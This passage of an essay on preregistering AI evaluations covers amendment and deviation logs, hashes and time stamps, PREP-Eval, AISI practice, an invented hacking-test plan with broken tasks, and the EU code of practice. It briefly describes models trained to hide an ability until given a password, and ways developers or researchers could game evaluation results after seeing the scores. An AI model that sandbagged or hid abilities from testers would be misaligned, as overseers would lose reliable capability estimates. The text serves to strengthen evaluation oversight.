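| Token limit per answer | 1,024 direct, 2,048 with a scaffold | 1,024 throughout, by mistake |
| Models | Five | Six, with Mistral Large 2 added before unblinding |
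| Main statistical model | Mixed model with a random effect for each question | Logistic regression with standard errors adjusted for repeated questions |
| Alternative analyses | About 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 main and 384 exploratory |
| Length of context around each question | Not specified | Short context only in the main analysis |

The token limit is the only clear deviation in the GLP sense, since the others were intended. It may have lowered some models' scores. Of the 625 empty answers that Gringras excluded, 519 had hit the limit. Gemini 3 Pro also gave unreadable answers more often through the one provider where the limit applied to its multiple-choice questions (3.0%, against 0.6% through the other two). Gringras reports that ReAct lowered Gemini's score on those questions by 1.6 points if unreadable answers counted as unsafe, and raised it by 0.6 points if they were left out.

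The change of statistical model is harder to assess because he did not fit the registered model to the same data, so readers cannot compare the results. The finding on map-reduce hardly depends on this change, since all 18 main alternative analyses showed that map-reduce lowered safety. The small effects of ReAct and the critic are less robust. Neither was statistically significant when he left out Claude Opus 4.6, which he had also used to build most of the testing software.

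Gringras marks the other four entries as resolved, meaning that the study now follows the registration. They concern the placement of the prompts, the scoring of refusals, the number of revisions after criticism and the tools available to ReAct. The entries don't describe what he did before the corrections. An OECD-style amendment would keep the original text beside the correction, so readers could see how the study had departed from the plan and whether correcting the departure changed the results.

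The paper has two other problems. In the sycophancy data, 2,000 answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he removed them all. He had also registered a follow-up experiment that required fresh questions, but all 600 questions he used were also in the main study. He did not run the registered tests on them and correctly calls the results descriptive. A reader who saw only the word "registered" beside the experiment would have expected much more.

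### Counting refusals by keyword

The registration's value is clearest in one of the resolved entries. The registration specified that a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, would judge whether each answer on XSTest and OR-Bench was a refusal. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras instead used a program that searched for typical refusal phrases. He later returned to the registered judge and compared the two methods on the same 11,622 answers.

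They agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A scaffolded model often reasons at length before it answers, and a keyword search easily misclassifies that reasoning as partial compliance.

Gringras concludes that the keyword search would have created, reversed or overstated four of his five exploratory findings about refusals. In one analysis, the keyword search flagged 39.3% of the intermediate calls as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. DeepSeek's answers to borderline questions appeared to soften by 14.2 points by keyword, but changed by 3.6 points in the opposite direction by the judge's scoring. Only the finding that map-reduce makes models less likely to refuse harmless requests was about the same under both methods (15.3 and 13.7 points).

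Because the plan named the judge, anyone who compared it with the earlier version could have objected. A plan to "measure refusals" would have permitted either method. But the registration establishes only which score counts as the main result, not which one is correct. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the judge on 94.7% of the answers in a validation sample, but in a smaller check by GPT-5.2, the kappa on these two benchmarks was only 0.49. Gringras says that blind rescoring by people would be a stronger check.

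A plan also cannot catch a programming error that nobody foresaw. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, one of his scripts looked for a single capital letter as the answer to a multiple-choice question. When a model began its answer with "I can determine that", the script recorded the answer as option I. This error contributed to a 48-point gap between two products, which shrank to 15 points after he fixed the script. He found the error by reading the raw answers, after the alternative analyses had failed to reveal it.

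### The same question with and without options

Map-reduce did so much damage partly because it changed the questions. When the model split a multiple-choice question into parts, it usually dropped the answer options, and only the last call included them again. When Gringras restored the options in the earlier calls for 200 questions, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss, but Llama 4 recovered none.

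The discovery led him to a further experiment on question format. He took 220 questions and gave them to five models in two versions, one with answer options and one without. This table gives the share of safe or correct answers:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| BBQ (bias) | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI (the old questions) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
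| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions changed scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on facts about AI, where the difference was well within the noise. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. A developer could still exploit them. With a pass mark of 60% for resisting sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 would fail the multiple-choice version (42.1%) and pass the open-ended one (75.0%). GPT-5.2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on the multiple-choice version but lower on the open-ended one.

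Gringras fixed the design of this experiment before he collected its data but after he had seen the main results, and he labels it exploratory throughout. He didn't have to be this cautious, since the experiment had a plan, but the label is justified because he had already seen how the same models did in a closely related test.

Even his main registration raises this problem. He ran a pilot on about 5% of the questions, discarded the answers and says that none of the main hypotheses drew on it. In another appendix, he describes pilot experiments on TruthfulQA that motivated the registered design. These may be different pilots. The registration date can't resolve this, because it doesn't show what anyone had already run.

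### Committing to the next model

A researcher can try a dozen prompts on a released model, preregister the one that supports the desired claim, and then present a rerun of that prompt as the first test. A sceptic who reruns the published prompt on the same model will probably get the same result, so the finding will look reproducible.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* proposes that researchers commit to their method before the model for the decisive test is released. The paper's own test on Grok 4.20 followed this procedure. The rule for which future models count must be precise enough for a stranger to apply. The team's rule covered the main conversational models of four companies, excluded small or specialised versions, and rejected any model that gave invalid answers more than half the time.

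The team tested the remedy on two tasks in which any positive finding would be false. In the first, models had to identify AI-generated texts among 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020, which presumably contained none because the public did not yet have access to capable chatbots. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in 49% of the pairs, so a claim that a diet had worked between the two days would be false.

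The 11 configurations included neutral prompts, prompts that hinted at the desired answer, a higher temperature (which makes a model's output more random) and batches of ten items. A configuration counted as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the diary pairs.

The test came a few days after the registration, when xAI released Grok 4.20. Seven configurations had succeeded on the previous model, GPT-5.4, and all but the high temperature setting in the diary task failed on Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, including the 14 earlier ones, 17 of 23 hacks in the review task (74%) and 32 of 44 in the diary task (73%) did not work on the next model.

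The team says in a footnote that GPT-5.4 was missing from the registered list of earlier models because it had only recently come out, and that this does not affect the confirmatory analysis. The second claim is not quite right, because the seven hacks are defined by GPT-5.4's results. But the omission did not make the result look better. GPT-5.3, the last model on the list, had five successful hacks, and none of them worked on Grok 4.20.

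The failure rate of about 73% is close to what chance would produce in the diary task. A coin tossed 100 times lands heads at least 53 times in about 31% of attempts, so if the models had guessed, a lucky configuration would have failed on the next model about 69% of the time. As the team acknowledges, a result from 100 pairs must reach 59% to be significant. Only two results in the diary task did, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the next model, GPT-5.3, they fell to 51% and 53%, so one still counted as a hack but neither was significant. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a fresh test removes lucky results, but weaker evidence that it removes the effect of a strongly biased prompt.

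Committing to a configuration in advance protects the result. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration had at least one configuration that produced a false finding. With Grok 4.20, a researcher who chose the configuration afterwards could have reported that 6% of the 2020 reviews were AI-generated.

With this remedy, a researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have had a median wait of only about ten days for the next model. When the team altered the diary data to contain a real effect, a test on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat test on the same model.

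A researcher determined to cheat could still register several plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. If each hack has an independent 27% chance of carrying over to the next model, at least one of five will carry over about 80% of the time. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, AsPredicted blocks near-identical registrations, and OSF makes every registration public after a waiting period. OSF's policy lets readers find the plans that didn't work, much like the master schedule in a GLP laboratory.

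### What hashes and time stamps prove

Some researchers keep the plan themselves and protect it with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

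*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* tested whether three models could work out the laws of invented worlds, such as one where a steady push gives an object a steady speed instead of accelerating it. Before collecting data for each world, the author wrote the hash of the locked plan into the file's header. Whenever somebody saved a change to the project, a program recalculated the hash and rejected the change if it no longer matched the one in the header. If a criterion proved faulty, the author would issue a new version of the plan with its own hash, declare the departure and leave the old version in place.

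The stated aim was to make quiet changes "impossible rather than merely discouraged". The hash check prevents accidental changes, but a person who edits the criteria on purpose can calculate the new hash and paste it into the header, and the check will pass. The edit would still show in the project's history, unless an owner who holds the only copy rewrites that too. The dates in the history are also weak evidence, because Git, the version-control system, takes them from the user's own computer.

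A hash by itself proves that a file is the same as when somebody recorded its hash, but not when they recorded it. To prove that a plan existed by a certain date, someone independent has to receive the plan or its hash and record the time, as AsPredicted and OSF do with registrations.

Neither a hash nor a time stamp is enough to show that the plan came before the results. Outsiders also need to know the earliest date the results could have existed. For the test on Grok 4.20, they could use the date xAI released the model. They also cannot tell from a hash or a time stamp whether the researcher kept other plans in reserve or followed the one on record.

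Hashes are useful for dangerous-capability tests because some plans, such as one for testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, may contain details that nobody should publish. The developer could publish only the hash and later show the plan to a trusted reader, who would recalculate the hash to check that the plan had not changed. The developer should add a string of random characters to the file before hashing it. Otherwise an outsider who knew most of the plan could guess the missing part, such as the pass mark, by hashing candidates until one matched.

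### A developer that has the model first

Committing to test the next release lets outsiders prove that their plan preceded their results, because they cannot use a model before it comes out. Developers have earlier access, so xAI employees could have run all 11 configurations on Grok 4.20 before March 25, registered the one they liked and still obtained a genuine time stamp. A developer that wants comparable proof needs a different event to establish the earliest date the results could have existed.

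One option is for a developer to deposit its plan for the next model before training begins, when there is nothing to test. Outsiders would have to trust the developer's word about when training began, or see its computing records. The plan would also be months old by the time of the test, and Anthropic has complained that good tests change too quickly to be fixed in advance. Amendments could update the plan, but by then the developer could be testing early versions of the model, so each amendment would raise the original question again.

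It seems more practical to withhold the test questions. An outside evaluator could write new tasks and keep them back until the developer has deposited its prompts, scaffold, number of attempts, token budget and pass criterion. No results on those tasks could exist before the evaluator handed them over, and both sides would know the date. For a similar reason, METR already uses different tasks to choose a scaffold and to measure the model. The protection is incomplete because the developer can practise on similar tasks and get a fair idea of the score. The evaluator also has to write new tasks every time, which is expensive if each one takes an expert days to solve.

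A hash of the model's weights would also prove which model the developer tested, because any further training changes the weights and therefore the hash. An inspector with access to both sets of weights could check that the tested model was the released one without publishing either. If Meta had given LMArena this hash for Llama 4 Maverick, anyone could have compared it with the hash of the downloadable version and seen that they differed.

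None of this reveals whether the developer rehearsed on tasks it already had. To show that, the developer would need to log every evaluation run before it starts and send a hash of the log to an outsider each day. It could then no longer remove an embarrassing run or backdate a plan. It could still run a test on a computer the log doesn't cover, so someone would have to compare the log with the company's computing records or ask the staff.

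A developer that has already tested the model can also say so in the plan. For example, it could write, "We ran this test twice on earlier versions, with scores of 14% and 17%, and then set the pass mark at 20%." Readers would learn what the company knew when it chose the pass mark, although the statement wouldn't prove that there were no other runs. Falsely claiming only two runs would be riskier for the company than silence, because any employee who ran a third could contradict it.

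## An evaluation plan with an amendment and deviation log

A developer that commits to an evaluation plan before a test has to decide what to write down and how to record later changes. Researchers and government institutes have published several templates that help with deciding what to write down. The GLP file, with its dated amendments and deviations, is still the more complete template for recording changes, and most of it applies to AI evaluations.

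### PREP-Eval

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluation into six phases. In phase one, the evaluators state the purpose and define success, including how much uncertainty they will accept in the result. In phase two, they choose the tests and specify the analysis. In phase three, they write a project plan and register everything they have decided so far. They then collect the data in phase four, analyse it in phase five, and draw conclusions and write the final report in phase six. The sequence resembles CRISP-DM, a late-1990s procedure for data-mining projects.

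The registration can be public, or private and shared only with a review board or another trusted party. Carro and colleagues see an advantage in letting outsiders comment on the plan. If a team secretly runs the study before registering its plan, and a reviewer then demands even a small change, the existing results will no longer match the plan.

Evaluators can change the plan at several points. In step 4.1, they run pilot tests, fix problems and document all changes. In step 5.1, they take a first look at the complete data and may adjust the analysis plan. In step 6.4, they explain any deviations in the final report and file that report with the registration.

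Step 5.1 is the weak point, because the evaluators have seen results by then. The final report should disclose the change, but readers may not learn which scores the team knew when it decided to make it. Carro and colleagues mention keeping every version of the plan in a system such as GitHub, which would help, but they treat this as optional. They call the two registrations, at the end of phases three and six, "the desirable minimum".

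The project page, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, lists six applications of the protocol, including a search for prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements, a test of a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. Five reconstruct studies that others had already carried out, and one is hypothetical. Some reconstructions stop after phase three.

The cases show that the same headings fit very different evaluations. They can't test whether registration deters or exposes changes, because a plan reconstructed from a published study will agree with that study. Carro and colleagues also warn that the studies often gave them too little information and that they may have misinterpreted some details. These problems slightly support their argument for better documentation.

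Two of the ten authors, Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert, work at the European Commission's AI Office. Their affiliation does not mean the Office has adopted the protocol. The paper mentions the Office only as an example of a regulator that could adopt such a standard in future.

### Exact settings and a limit on retries

PREP-Eval is a guide to the whole project, while Vaccaro's template for behavioural experiments with AI agents is more exact about the settings. Researchers enter the full model identifier, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4", and the date they accessed it. For a downloadable model, they give the hash of the weights and note any quantization, a form of compression that can alter the answers. They copy every prompt verbatim and list the temperature and the token, time and retry limits. If another model grades the answers, they include its version and prompt too.

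Even a detail like the retry limit can change an evaluation's conclusion. Suppose a model refuses half of all requests at random and solves 30% of the tasks it attempts. If testers count each refusal as a failure, the expected score is 15%. If they repeat a refused request up to three times, the model will attempt about 94% of the tasks and the expected score is 28%. With a threshold of 20%, the two retry policies lead to opposite conclusions.

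Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how many choices a plan can leave open. It combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two outlier rules into 2,430 versions of the experiment. A plan that fixed everything except the system prompt and the outlier rule would still leave six versions to choose from. Vaccaro describes the simulation as an illustration of the problem, and it does not test the template.

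Researchers also declare how many prompts and models they tried in pilots, and confirm that they have not begun collecting the data. If they expect to adapt the experiment, they can approve the amendment in advance by registering a decision rule. In Vaccaro's example, researchers add 500 tokens of context if the pilot score is under 20%, and use harder questions from a reserve set if it is over 90%.

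Horton and colleagues, whom Vaccaro quotes, doubt that preregistration is worth the trouble when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro answers that cheap, fast experiments make it easy to keep trying versions until one works, and that rerunning the published version won't reveal this search. Her answer is even stronger for an unreleased model, because outsiders can't run it at all.

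### What AISI fixes before it gets the model

In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), AISI described how it preregisters its evaluations. Before its testers get access to a model, they design the experiments and draft the report, and colleagues review and approve both. The preregistration covers the risk model, the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the headline statements that the testers expect to make. It also includes guidelines for elicitation, but not the final prompts, tool setup or hyperparameters (settings such as temperature).

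AISI gives practical reasons. Testers often work against a release date, and a finished design lets them start at once and still have time for quality checks. The stated aims do not include letting outsiders compare the plan with the report, although external advisers may comment on the design. Leaving out the final prompts makes sense, since nobody can tune a prompt for a model they have never used. But if AISI recorded nothing further before the final run, the testers could still choose among prompts after seeing the scores.

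In July 2025, AISI announced a checklist for elicitation experiments. Testers following it establish a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They look for obvious failures to fix and work through prompting techniques that might improve performance. They report both negative and positive results to their colleagues in a common format. The more creative parts of elicitation remain "evolving norms". The negative results would also interest outside readers, because they show how many configurations the testers tried before settling on one.

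Preregistration has since entered international guidance. *Best Practice* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance from NIST, the American standards agency, that was open for comment until March 31, 2026. The Network's glossary calls preregistration best practice and defines it almost exactly as AISI does, so an internally approved plan would qualify. The guide does not cover the interpretation of results, which would include a pass criterion.

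It is stricter about tuning. Evaluators should record each change to a prompt or setting, the reason for it and its effect on the results. They should keep three separate sets of tasks: two to five for exploration, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% for the final test. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, and they work badly for small collections. With 40 tasks, the final test would have 8 to 12, and one task would change the score by about 8 to 12.5 percentage points.

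### A one-page plan

A GLP protocol translates fairly easily into an AI evaluation plan. The model corresponds to the test substance, the tasks to the animals, and elicitation effort to the dose.

A developer that tests a new model every few weeks will not want to write a full plan each time. The OECD's arrangement for routine studies suits it better, with one general plan for all models and a short supplement for each. The following invented plan is for a test of hacking ability:

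| GLP protocol | General plan | Supplement for each model |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Find out whether the model can break into a small company's network without expert help | None |
| Test substance and batch | The version intended for release, with safeguards off | Version, hash of the weights, provider |
| Animals and their number | 40 tasks, version 1.0.0, which the people tuning the prompts have not seen | None |
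| Route of administration | Standard scaffold with a command line | Full prompts, temperature, reasoning setting |
| Dose and frequency | Ten attempts per task, up to 50 million tokens each | Any increase |
| Measurements and records | A task is solved if at least one attempt retrieves a hidden file; testers keep all transcripts | None |
| Control of bias | A reviewer who does not know the total score rules on suspected cheating | Reviewer's name |
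| Statistical methods | Share of tasks solved | None |
| No equivalent: pass criterion | Under 20% is below the threshold; 20% or more requires extra safeguards | None |
| No equivalent: earlier tests | Testers disclose all earlier runs of these tasks | Dates and scores, or "none" |
| Dated signature | Head of evaluations, before access to the model | Head of evaluations, before the first attempt |

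The developer signs the two documents at different times. It deposits the general plan before the testers have the model, as AISI does with its preregistration. The testers then tune their prompts on other tasks, log each iteration, as the Network recommends, and enter the final prompts in the supplement. They deposit the supplement before anyone runs the 40 tasks. Depositing the prompts separately fills the gap in AISI's preregistration without requiring anyone to guess the right prompt in advance. Each deposit needs an outside time stamp.

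The plan looks tight, but it has a hole in the line on statistical methods.

### Six broken tasks

Testing begins on May 4. By the evening of May 7, the testers have made all 400 planned attempts and the model has solved seven tasks. The next day, an engineer reading the transcripts notices that in one task the target server never started. She checks the other tasks and finds five more with the same fault. These six tasks were impossible to solve, so the seven solved tasks are all among the remaining 34.

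"Share of tasks solved" doesn't specify how to count the broken tasks. If the testers count them as failures, the score is 7/40, or 17.5%, and the model is below the threshold. If the testers exclude them, the score is 7/34, or 20.6%, and the developer has to add safeguards.

The plan promised 40 working tasks and the model received 34. Nobody intended this, so it belongs in the log as a deviation:

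| Field | Deviation 1 |
|---|---|
| Date and author | May 8, test engineer; acknowledged by the head of evaluations on the same day |
| What happened | The target servers for tasks 4, 9, 18, 22, 31 and 37 did not start, so no attempt could succeed |
| Results known at the time | All planned attempts were complete; the engineer knew that the model had solved seven tasks |
| Search for similar faults | The engineer ran a known solution on all 40 tasks, solved and unsolved |
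| Effect on the result | 17.5% with the broken tasks as failures, 20.6% without them; the verdict differs |
| Action | Add the safeguards for now, repair the six tasks, give the model ten attempts at each, and report all the figures |

GLP does not require the line on known results, but it belongs in every entry because it lets a reader identify a post hoc change without reconstructing the order of events from the raw data.

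The line on the search for similar faults is there to prevent a subtler bias, which comes from searching selectively. Testers who want a higher score will look for faults in the tasks the model failed, and those who want a lower score will look for leaked answers in the tasks it solved. Either search can find real faults and still move the score in the direction the testers wanted. Checking all 40 tasks in the same way avoids this bias.

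The 20.6% figure is the better provisional result. A server's failure to start is not evidence about the model, and a developer should not benefit from its own broken equipment in a test of dangerous capabilities. But excluding the six tasks could overstate the model's ability. If complicated networks are both harder to break into and more likely to crash, those tasks were harder than average, and the model might have failed them all anyway.

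Repairing the tasks is better than arguing about them. The final score could be anything from 7/40 to 13/40, or 17.5% to 32.5%. One success among the six would bring it to 8/40, exactly 20%, which already requires safeguards. If the model solves the repaired tasks at the same rate as the other 34, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (27/34)^6 ≈ 0.75.

A developer that reported 17.5% and stopped there would be relying on a verdict that a few hours of repairs would probably overturn.

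A larger problem with the pass criterion is that, if the 40 tasks stand for a wider class of break-ins, seven successes are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 32% for 7/40 and from about 10% to 37% for 7/34, so both include the 20% threshold. To show with 95% confidence that the model's true rate is under 20%, the developer would need three or fewer successes out of 40. The plan could have required that, but only before the run, since a developer with seven successes has an obvious reason to prefer the looser rule.

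The developer should also keep the problem from recurring with the next model. A revised general plan could require staff to run a known solution on every task before testing starts, and to exclude and repair any task that breaks later. The Network recommends version numbers in which the last digit marks bug fixes and the middle digit marks additions or adjustments. The repaired tasks would become version 1.0.1, so a reader could tell which results came from the faulty set.

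### A new tool halfway through

The log also has an earlier entry. On May 5, with half the tasks finished, the testers saw that the model often got stuck on compiled programs, which consist of machine code that is hard to read. They wanted to give it a decompiler, a tool that translates such code back into something closer to what a programmer wrote. This was a deliberate change, so it required an amendment:

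| Field | Amendment 1 |
|---|---|
| Date and signature | May 5, head of evaluations, before any attempt with the new tool |
| Original text | "Standard scaffold with a command line" |
| New text | "Standard scaffold with a command line. In a second run of all 40 tasks, the model also has a decompiler" |
| Reason | In nine of the first 20 tasks, the model tried and failed to read a compiled program |
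| Results known at the time | Tasks 1 to 20 complete, three solved |
| Expected effect on the score | Increase |
| Treatment of the original plan | Testers complete the first run without the decompiler and report both results |

The obvious shortcut would have been to switch on the decompiler for tasks 21 to 40. Here is what each approach gives if the model solves ten tasks with the tool, five in each half:

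| Run | Tasks solved | Broken tasks as failures | Broken tasks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned tools throughout | 7 | 17.5% | 20.6% |
| Decompiler throughout | 10 | 25.0% | 29.4% |
| Decompiler from task 21 | 8 | 20.0% | 23.5% |

The last row combines three successes without the decompiler and five with it. The combined score doesn't measure the model's ability with either set of tools, and nobody could compare it with another model's score. A full second run avoids this but requires another 400 attempts. At the roughly $10 per attempt that AISI reported for a cap of 50 million tokens, those would cost about $4,000, which is too little to justify publishing the combined score instead.

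The developer should base its safety decision on the second complete run, because decompilers are freely available and an attacker would have one. That run's score is over the threshold even if the broken tasks count as failures, so the dispute about the six servers no longer affects the verdict. The first complete run is still useful for comparing this model with older ones that had no decompiler.

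The testers should not merge the runs by counting a task as solved if the model solved it in either run. That would give each task 20 attempts, while the pass criterion is defined for ten.

The same form would also work for a more suspect change. If the testers had removed a tool on May 5, the entry would list "decrease" as the expected effect, and they would still have to report the original run. They could argue that the tool was unrealistic, and readers could judge that argument. To rule out backdating, the developer should send each entry, or its hash, to an outsider on the day it is written.

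### When the method has to fit the model

The main objection to a fixed plan is that good elicitation must adapt to the model. AISI says current methods are inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. The Network similarly says that if a prompt doesn't suit a model, a low score is weak evidence of what the model could do with a better one. If every tester had to use last year's prompt, the scores would be comparable, but the tests would miss dangerous abilities.

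This is a strong objection to fixing the prompt before anyone has used the model, but a much weaker one to the two-part plan, in which testers adapt their methods on separate tasks and then commit to them before the final test. AISI and METR already separate the tasks this way.

Testers can also adapt during the final test if they follow a rule. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the results are still uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. The number of runs then depends on the data, but the stopping rule can stay the same. The choice of rule matters a great deal. If testers could stop whenever the score was under 20%, a model that solves a quarter of all tasks would have a 24% chance of failing the first five, and testers could then stop and report a score under 20%. A rule that depends on precision doesn't let them stop just because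 the score is low.

Separate tuning tasks do not solve the whole problem, because some difficulties appear only in the final test. The invented testers might have tuned their scaffold on short tasks with no compiled programs, and would then have had no reason to add a decompiler before May 5. A final test of 40 tasks would also require 133 to 200 tasks in total under the Network's rule of thumb. Few evaluators could produce that many if each task takes an expert days to write.

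### A minimum effort that can only raise the finding

One reply is that the plan should fix only a minimum effort, say ten attempts per task, 50 million tokens per attempt and 40 staff hours of tuning. Testers could then explore as they liked, with new tools, more attempts or better prompts, and any dangerous ability they found this way would count. If they found nothing more, the result from the minimum effort would stand. The decompiler run is an example of this rule.

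The rule suits danger tests because trying ten extra scaffolds can only make a developer's own model look more dangerous. It therefore makes sense to allow the extra attempts, as long as the testers log them.

Testers can meet the minimum and still test the model poorly. Forty hours spent on an unsuitable scaffold still satisfy the plan, and ten attempts with a prompt the model misunderstands reveal little more than one. *The Elicitation Game* examines an extreme case, models trained to hide an ability until they receive a password. If such a model never succeeds without the password, ten thousand attempts without it will give the same score as ten. The paper also notes that in many cases people have elicited new abilities from models long after their release, so a minimum that was adequate in May may be too low by December.

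A plan can protect against some of this by requiring testers to reach a certain result as well as make a certain effort. The Network advises evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's published scores, in case a provider is running a degraded version of the model. The same check would also expose careless elicitation. If the developer advertises 80% on a public coding benchmark and the safety testers get 55%, the testers have more work to do before they start the final test. A model could still pass this check while hiding an ability in biology.

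A strict one-way rule would also make mistakes permanent. If the model solved three extra tasks because someone left the answers on the server, those successes should not count, even though removing them lowers the score. The plan therefore needs an exception for cheating and leaked answers, but the report should still give the score with the disputed successes included, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

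The harder problem is that unlimited exploration can push almost any model over the threshold. Even the model with a 1% success rate in the example at the start reaches it with 23 attempts per task. The successes are real, but the 20% threshold was meant for ten attempts, and with many more it no longer separates dangerous models from the rest. The plan would have to limit the extra effort that counts towards the verdict to what a real attacker could manage. If the plan doesn't set that limit in advance, the developer can dismiss an unwelcome finding as unrealistic, and the verdict again depends on a post hoc choice.

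AISI tests models in tiers, so the effort it spends depends on earlier results. It starts with quick automated tests. If they give a concerning or surprising result, testers spend a week or two on tailored elicitation, then possibly several weeks on expert testing. This saves time, but a model that wrongly gets a low score in the first tier may never reach the second. AISI acknowledges this risk and says that how well one tier can stand in for another is an open question. A developer could limit the damage by sending a few randomly chosen low-scoring models to the next tier and recording how often the verdict changes.

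Finally, a developer that knows extra work can only hurt its case has a strong incentive to do only the minimum. The plan permits exploration but doesn't require it. An outside team would have less reason to stop early, so the developer could commit in the general plan to giving one a fixed period with each model, perhaps ten working days before release. If the developer cut that to three days, it would log the change as an amendment, with a reason and a signature.

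## The EU code of practice and audit laws: who could compare plan and report

A developer's plan and log of changes help outsiders only if someone outside the company is allowed to compare them with the final report. In the European Union, the obvious candidate is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act on companies that make general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks). The safety and security chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how the makers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. The Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed, and Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are among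 them.

The chapter does not require developers to submit a plan for each evaluation before running it. The AI Office gets a developer's general criteria and, around the time of release, a detailed report. It can therefore see whether the developer changed its criteria, but not whether the developer changed the number of attempts.

### What a developer must set in advance

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a document much like Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework must describe and justify "trigger points", the moments in a model's development when the company will run quick extra tests. A trigger could be a date, a stage of development or a certain amount of training compute. The framework also contains the risk acceptance criteria, the company's rules for deciding whether a model's risks are acceptable.

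These criteria must include risk tiers for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The company defines each tier by what a model can do. The tiers must be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. When the company applies them, it adds a safety margin to allow for under-elicitation and other uncertainties.

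This goes further than GLP, which does not require a pass criterion. But a tier can be measurable without naming a test. "Can break into a small company's network without expert help" would probably count as measurable, but it does not specify the 40 tasks, ten attempts or 20% threshold in the invented hacking test. A company could choose all three after seeing the scores and still comply with its framework.

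The deadlines are also not tied to the start of testing. A company must finalise its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. A first framework will often still come before the final tests, because companies have to notify the Commission once they know they are developing such a model. But the code does not stop a company from updating its framework at any later time, including while tests are running.

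### What the AI Office receives

| Document | When the AI Office gets it |
|---|---|
| Framework, with risk tiers and trigger points | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Update to the framework, with a changelog | Within five business days of the company's final approval |
| Model Report, with results, scoring and elicitation | By the model's release, or up to 15 business days later |
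| Detailed evaluation records | On request, for at least ten years after release |
| Plan for a single evaluation | No requirement |

The Model Report, the main account of the tests, must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks (roughly, large-scale harms from the most capable models). It must also explain how the company ran the tests, scored them and elicited the model's abilities. The company decides which results are relevant. If it ran a test ten times and considered nine runs preliminary, the AI Office might never learn of those nine.

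A company that uses the 15-day delay sends the AI Office an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model, but that report doesn't have to contain the evaluation results. The AI Office may therefore have to wait up to three weeks after release to see the results behind those reasons.

The company also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. In the invented hacking test, six of 40 tasks were broken, so 15% of the transcripts came from a server that never started. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of them is about

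1 − 0.85^5 ≈ 0.56.

With 30 transcripts, the chance would exceed 99%, and the AI Office may ask for more samples. This is a useful check on the runs a company reports, but it can't reveal a run the company left out.

The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the company's case for the model's safety would no longer hold. For example, a company might write that the case fails if a new tool doubles the model's success rate at hacking. These conditions limit what the company can claim later, but they do little to protect the original verdict, because the company writes them after it has seen the results.

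### How the company records changes

Whenever a company updates its framework, it must add a version number, the date and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". The same rule applies to the Model Report. Each changelog entry resembles a GLP amendment, but it doesn't have to state which test results the company knew when it made the change. Anthropic's public changelog doesn't state this either.

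The code also has a counterpart to the deviation record. At least once a year after a model's release, the company reviews its framework and lists "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". This list would include a skipped trigger point or a missed deadline, but it would include a changed prompt or a discarded run only if the framework had fixed the prompt or the rules for discarding runs. A yearly review is also a poor substitute for a note written on the day of the deviation. The rule on notifying the AI Office mentions the framework and its updates but not this review.

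The European Commission's code warns that information about a serious incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident, so companies need to document it beforehand. Information about evaluations can be lost in the same way. But for key decisions in risk assessment, the code lets a company leave its records scattered and compile them only when the AI Office asks. A summary written for the regulator two years later could not show when somebody changed a pass criterion, though dated emails still could.

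### Elicitation and outside evaluators

The code is more demanding on elicitation. Testers must use state-of-the-art methods and at least match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. They must also test the model as it is expected to be used, for example with the tools that customers will have. The decompiler in the invented test would probably fall under this rule, because real attackers have one. Testing teams need enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates". Like METR's guidelines, this rule is meant to prevent scores that are too low.

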